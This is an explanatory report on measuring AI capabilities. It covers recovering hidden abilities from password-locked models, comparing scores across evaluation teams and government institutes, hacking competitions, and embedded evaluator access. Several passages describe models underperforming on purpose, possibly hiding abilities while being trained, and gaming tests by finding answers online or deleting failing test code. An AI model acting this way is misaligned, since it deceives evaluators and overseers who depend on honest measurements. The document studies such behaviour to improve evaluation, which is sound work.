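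Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a few examples were enough to unlock the ability because they had mostly trained the model to be good at the task before hiding it, so the ability was complete and ready for use. An ability that a model has never practised may be scattered over facts and skills that it has never combined, and a few examples may not be enough to bring it out. To see whether the order of training matters, they compared tiny models that learned the lock from the start with others that were locked afterwards. Those locked from the start needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, much as a spike is harder to extract after it has stood in the sample for some time. The number was still small, and the task was a toy problem with short sequences of digits.

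Many of the gains found later in unchanged models came from a larger token budget, and a password lock does not imitate a shortage of tokens. Le and colleagues found that their locks worked like a switch, with the score staying low and then rising sharply as they moved one internal value towards its unlocked level. A model that needs 50 million tokens for a hacking task has no such switch, so a method could recover 100% of a locked ability and still miss everything the model could do with more tokens. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that their models do not show what tools or extensive fine-tuning could add.

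Other locks are harder to undo, so the share recovered from them would be too low an estimate for ordinary models. Hofstätter and colleagues reinforced some locks with circuit breaking, which trains the model to disrupt its own internal activity when the password is missing. When Le and colleagues built such a model, fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the gap and grafting recovered none of it. On a published model of this type, grafting seemed to recover 89% when they scored only the answer letter, but much of the model's text was incoherent, and the share fell to 35% when they counted only coherent answers. Reinforced locks do not always resist fine-tuning, though, and on one such Mistral model Niyigaba and colleagues reached 58% accuracy, twice that on the version with a plain lock.

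A lock that covers only one kind of task can also be hard to find. Training Cedar on one task usually improved its scores on the others, because it underperformed on nearly all of them. Oak underperformed only on hacking, and training it on other tasks did not improve its hacking score. A model that hid an ability for reasons of its own might resist in other ways, such as by performing well whenever it recognised that it was being trained. Taylor and colleagues consider this possible but did not test it. They add that such a model might have to reason about what to hide, which could reveal that it was hiding something.

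The evidence from reinforced and selective locks matters most if a developer, or the model itself, is trying to deceive the evaluator. For a model that nobody has tried to lock, the larger risk is that the recovered share is too high. The evidence for this is indirect, because none of these experiments measured a planted and a natural shortfall of known size in the same model.

An evaluator could compare a method's recovery of planted and natural shortfalls using a model whose score has already risen through better elicitation, much as a chemist spikes a certified reference material to compare the recovery of added and native analyte. Suppose a model scored 30% in its first test and 45% in a later one, and the method under study raises the 30% to 36%. The method recovers 6/15 = 0.40 of the natural shortfall known so far. If it recovers 0.95 of an ability planted in a copy of the model, the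 ratio of natural to planted recovery is 0.40/0.95 = 0.42. An evaluator who divided the recovered part of a natural shortfall by 0.95 instead of 0.40 would then miss more than half of that shortfall.

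## Different evaluators testing the same AI model

An evaluator can also compare its score with those of other teams that test the same model on the same tasks, as laboratories do in a proficiency test. A consensus is a good reference value when some participants overestimate and others underestimate, so that their errors partly cancel, but AI evaluators mostly underestimate. If four teams find that a model solves 30% of the tasks and a fifth team gets it to solve 45% by legitimate means, the model can solve about 45%, and the average of 33% is too low.

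### The best score and the average

Random error in the scores tends to make the highest one too high. Suppose five teams are equally good at elicitation and would each score 40% on an endless supply of similar tasks, and each score has an independent standard error of 3 points. The chance that all five scores fall below 40% is 1 in 32, so the highest is nearly always too high. The largest of five values from a normal distribution lies on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected highest score is 40 + 1.163 × 3 = 43.5%, or 3.5 points too high. The average of the five scores does not have this bias, and its standard error is only 1.3 points.

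| Number of equally good teams | Expected excess of the highest score, in points |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.6 |
| 20 | 5.6 |

The excess nearly disappears when the teams differ widely in skill. If their true success rates are 45, 40, 38, 35 and 30%, with the same standard error, the expected highest score is about 45.3%, because a weaker team seldom overtakes the best one by luck. The average is 37.6%, which is 7.4 points below the best team's true rate.

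The chi-squared test for reference materials that disagree can help an evaluator choose between the best score and the average as the reference. If the five teams reported 45, 40, 38, 35 and 30%, the chi-squared sum would be 13.9, above the critical value of 9.5 for five results. The teams would then differ by more than random error, and the best score would be the better reference. If the sum is close to 4, as expected for equally good teams, the average is better.

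A cleaner remedy is to use one set of tasks to pick the best team's procedure, then run that procedure again on new tasks. The second score has no upward bias from the selection. Giving all teams the same tasks also reduces that bias, because a set that happens to be easy raises every score, and only the errors that differ between teams affect which score is highest. But the shared error remains, and comparing the teams can't reveal it.

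The highest score must also be valid. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government institutes that test AI, warns that models can score highly by finding the answers online or removing test code that fails. An evaluator who always takes the highest score will tend to pick such cases, so someone should read the transcripts of the highest-scoring runs before the score is accepted.

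### Joint tests by government institutes

The network has members from nine countries and the European Union. It published a pilot test that comes close to a proficiency test under its earlier name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions can't be answered from the text.

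On GSM8K, all three institutes put eight solved examples in the prompt and asked the model to reason step by step. Singapore's score was 89.9%, the United Kingdom's 94.8% and the United States' 96.4%. The institutes then compared their code and transcripts and traced the differences to their limits on answer length and to how their programs extracted the final answer. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

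On SQuAD2.0, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. The score gives partial credit when an answer overlaps with the correct one.

| Institute | Solved examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| United States | 0 | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The standard deviation between the three scores is 4.7 points, more than ten times the uncertainties that the British and American institutes stated. This is dark uncertainty of the kind that Thompson and Ellison found between laboratories, but here the cause is known. The American team had spent extra time improving its prompt. If its score is valid, the average of 77.8 is 5 points too low and the British score is 11% too low. Because the American team changed both the reasoning and the instructions, the comparison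 does not show how much each change contributed.

NAAIMES calls tuning a prompt on the test questions one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping 20 to 30% for the final score. When tasks are scarce, this split makes the final score much less precise. With 200 tasks, only 40 to 60 would remain for the final score, and at a success rate of 50% its standard error would be 6 to 8 points, compared with 3.5 points if all 200 were used. With that larger standard error, the highest score among five equally good teams would be 8 to 9 points too high on average if their errors were independent.

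The network's second exercise, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), examined whether results change with the language of the test. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, which tested agents in 2025. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Singapore ran the main tests on two models, and the other institutes translated tasks and judged the transcripts in their languages. Depending on the language, one model handled about 33 to 57% of the tasks safely, and the other handled 14 to 35% safely.

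These ranges reflect the languages, the quality of the translations and the people who judged the transcripts. They do not measure how much evaluators differ in elicitation, because one institute ran the agents. Two language models also judged the transcripts. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human judges on 15 to 36% of the tasks and the other on 23 to 41%. Two teams could therefore report different results for identical transcripts. For this reason, NAAIMES wants all teams to score answers in the same way, but it allows different prompts and settings for each model when the aim is to find its best performance.

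In the other part of the exercise, on hacking, the British and Australian institutes and the EU AI Office tested two open models on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier benchmark with 79 tasks. They agreed on a common set-up with ten attempts per task, and each then varied different settings. Doubling one model's token budget hardly helped on Cybench. On Intercode, the stronger model solved 67.5% of tasks with the standard prompt and about 62 to 63% with two alternatives. The statistical analysis found no significant effect from changing the prompt or removing a tool. The clearest effect came from temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. Raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 reduced the stronger model's average score on Intercode by 39%.

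Seah and colleagues report these results by model and setting, which shows how much small changes in one set-up affect the score. A team that built a very different agent might still have found a much higher score.

### Hacking competitions open to outsiders

In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) tried to find such teams by opening two hacking competitions to AI agents. Each challenge hid a piece of text, called a flag, which a competitor could obtain only by breaking a cipher or exploiting a flaw in a program. Palisade Research, where Petrov and Volkov work, also entered agents, including React&Plan, which it had developed earlier for hacking tasks, and Claude Code, Anthropic's ready-made programming agent, with a prompt for hacking challenges.

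| Agent | Entered by | First competition (20 challenges) | Second competition (62 challenges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Outside team | 19 | 20 |
| Claude Code | Palisade | 19 | 5 |
| FCT | Outside team | 19 | – |
| Imperturbable | Outside team | 19 | – |
| Cyagent | Outside team | 18 | – |
| Project S1ngularity | Outside team | 14 | – |
| React&Plan | Palisade | 14 | 2 |
| Aider | Palisade | – | 3 |

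Palisade chose the difficulty of the first competition so that React&Plan would solve about half of the 20 challenges. React&Plan solved 14, and four other agents solved 19 each, which put the best of them in the top 5% of about 400 teams. The prize money for this result was $7,500.

In the first competition, the best outside teams only equalled Palisade's Claude Code agent, so the result doesn't show that outsiders elicit more than an in-house team. Claude Code, a ready-made product, beat the agent that Palisade had developed for hacking, which shows that an evaluator can misjudge which of its own agents is best. The challenges were also so easy that they didn't separate the leading teams. The CAI team had spent about 500 hours on its agent and the Imperturbable team 17 hours, yet both solved 19 challenges.

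The second competition had harder challenges and over 8,000 human teams. The outside agent, CAI, solved 32% of the challenges, and Palisade's best agent solved 8%. The difference is about 3.5 times its standard error, so it is probably not due to luck. Even CAI's score probably understates what the agent could do. The competition ran for several days, but according to *CAI* (2025), the team's own account, the agent was in 22nd place when the team stopped it after three hours, and it finished 859th.

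Neither competition measures the elicitation gap of a single model. The teams built their own agents, so part of the difference between two scores may come from the models inside them. To measure the gap, an organiser would have to fix the model, the token budget and the scoring, and let the teams choose the prompts and scaffold.

An open competition also measures only what its entrants can do. Palisade invited nine companies that build hacking agents, and none accepted, although another company entered uninvited. Petrov and Volkov suggest that such companies may have no need to prove themselves in public. A malicious group would have even less reason to enter. Crowdsourcing therefore raises the lower bound on what a model can do but doesn't provide an upper bound.

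Petrov and Volkov also cite two earlier cases in which a second team found much higher scores. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 reported success rates of 5% on one kind of software flaw and 24% on another, and Google's Project Zero raised these to 100% and 76% by changing the agent. On the Intercode benchmark, Palisade raised an earlier score of up to 40% to 92% after five weeks of work. Petrov and Volkov attribute both Intercode scores to GPT-4o, but they cite a 2023 paper for the lower one. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, so part of the rise probably comes from a newer model.

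### When the teams share their tools

Palisade's three agents in the second competition solved 2, 3 and 5 of the 62 challenges. About two thirds of the challenges required the agent to communicate with another computer, and Palisade had not designed its software for that. This does not fully explain the low scores, since about twenty challenges did not require it and the best of the three agents solved only five. An evaluator who saw only the scores would not have known that the agents shared this weakness, and might have concluded that AI agents could solve about 5% of such challenges.

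Different organisations can have the same bias if they use the same public scaffold. Suppose five teams use one that discards old information too early, and each finds a success rate of about 30%, with an independent standard error of 3 points. Their average has a standard error of 1.3 points. If a scaffold with a better memory would have given 45%, the average is 15 points too low. Taking the highest of the five scores would recover only about 3.5 of those points on average, and only because of random error. Adding more teams that use the same scaffold would not reduce the bias, just as adding laboratories that share an incomplete extraction would not.

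Faults in the tasks have the same effect. In the joint hacking tests, the instructions for one Intercode task named a file that did not exist, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, the agent had to download a file but could not reach it from the test environment. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The search cannot show that the fault caused each failure, and Seah and colleagues think more capable models could have worked around many of them. Reading the transcripts exposed the faults. Comparing results between institutes would not have, because every institute that ran the same tasks would have lost the same points.

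NAAIMES recommends established evaluation software because it reduces programming errors and makes results easier to reproduce. Teams can keep these benefits by sharing the tasks and the scoring program while at least one team builds its own scaffold. AISI points out that elicitation methods often transfer poorly from one model or task to another, so teams would have to repeat the exercise for new models.

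### Developer and outside evaluator

A model's developer is usually the best-placed team to run a second test. It knows how it trained the model, can switch off safeguards that make the model refuse a task, and can train the model further. If the developer gets a higher score than an outside team, that is useful evidence that the outside test missed something. If the outside team gets the higher score, the developer's elicitation was too weak, which matters most when a low score would allow the developer to release the model.

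Suppose a developer reports a score of 60% and an outside evaluator reports 50%, each with a standard error of 3 points. The difference is 2.4 times its standard error, so it is probably real, but it could have several causes. The outside evaluator may have had a smaller token budget or tested a version with active safeguards. The company that runs the model may have stored its weights less precisely to save memory, which can make the model weaker. NAAIMES advises evaluators to record such settings and to check early results against the developer's published scores. This check can reveal a broken test, but it can also create false agreement, because an evaluator who looks for faults only until the scores match will stop too early if the developer's score is too low.

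An outside review may assess a developer's reasoning without producing a second score. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR, which had access to unpublished material, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this claim. The disagreement is about reasoning, so it can't be used to calculate an elicitation gap.

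To compare scores fairly, an outside evaluator needs the same model version, tasks and scoring as the developer, along with the developer's settings and transcripts. To find out whether the developer missed something, it must also be free to try its own scaffold, a larger budget and further training. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the evaluation organisation Apollo Research notes that outsiders often received only the final version, shortly before release, so they could not check a developer's result for an earlier version already in use inside the company.

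In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. The company wants to close the gap between what it knows about its systems and what evaluators know. It also requires evaluators to be independent, which includes holding no shares in the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six employees received company equipment and workspace. This access lets METR see how Anthropic gets the most out of a model. But if METR used only Anthropic's scaffolds, its tests could also share the scaffolds' weaknesses.

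Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information from its publications. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research. It includes METR's main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but readers cannot check the missing evidence or use it to repeat the measurement. For a capability score, the developer could avoid much of this problem by letting the evaluator publish the token budget, the number of attempts and a description of the scaffold, even if the tasks are too dangerous to release.

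OpenAI's arrangement, announced in November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, covers four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, which examine behaviour such as deception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

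*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot that gives six Apollo Research staff limited access for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite answer. Apollo's agreement allows it to explain the limits of its work publicly. If it couldn't, readers could mistake an incomplete search for one that found nothing.
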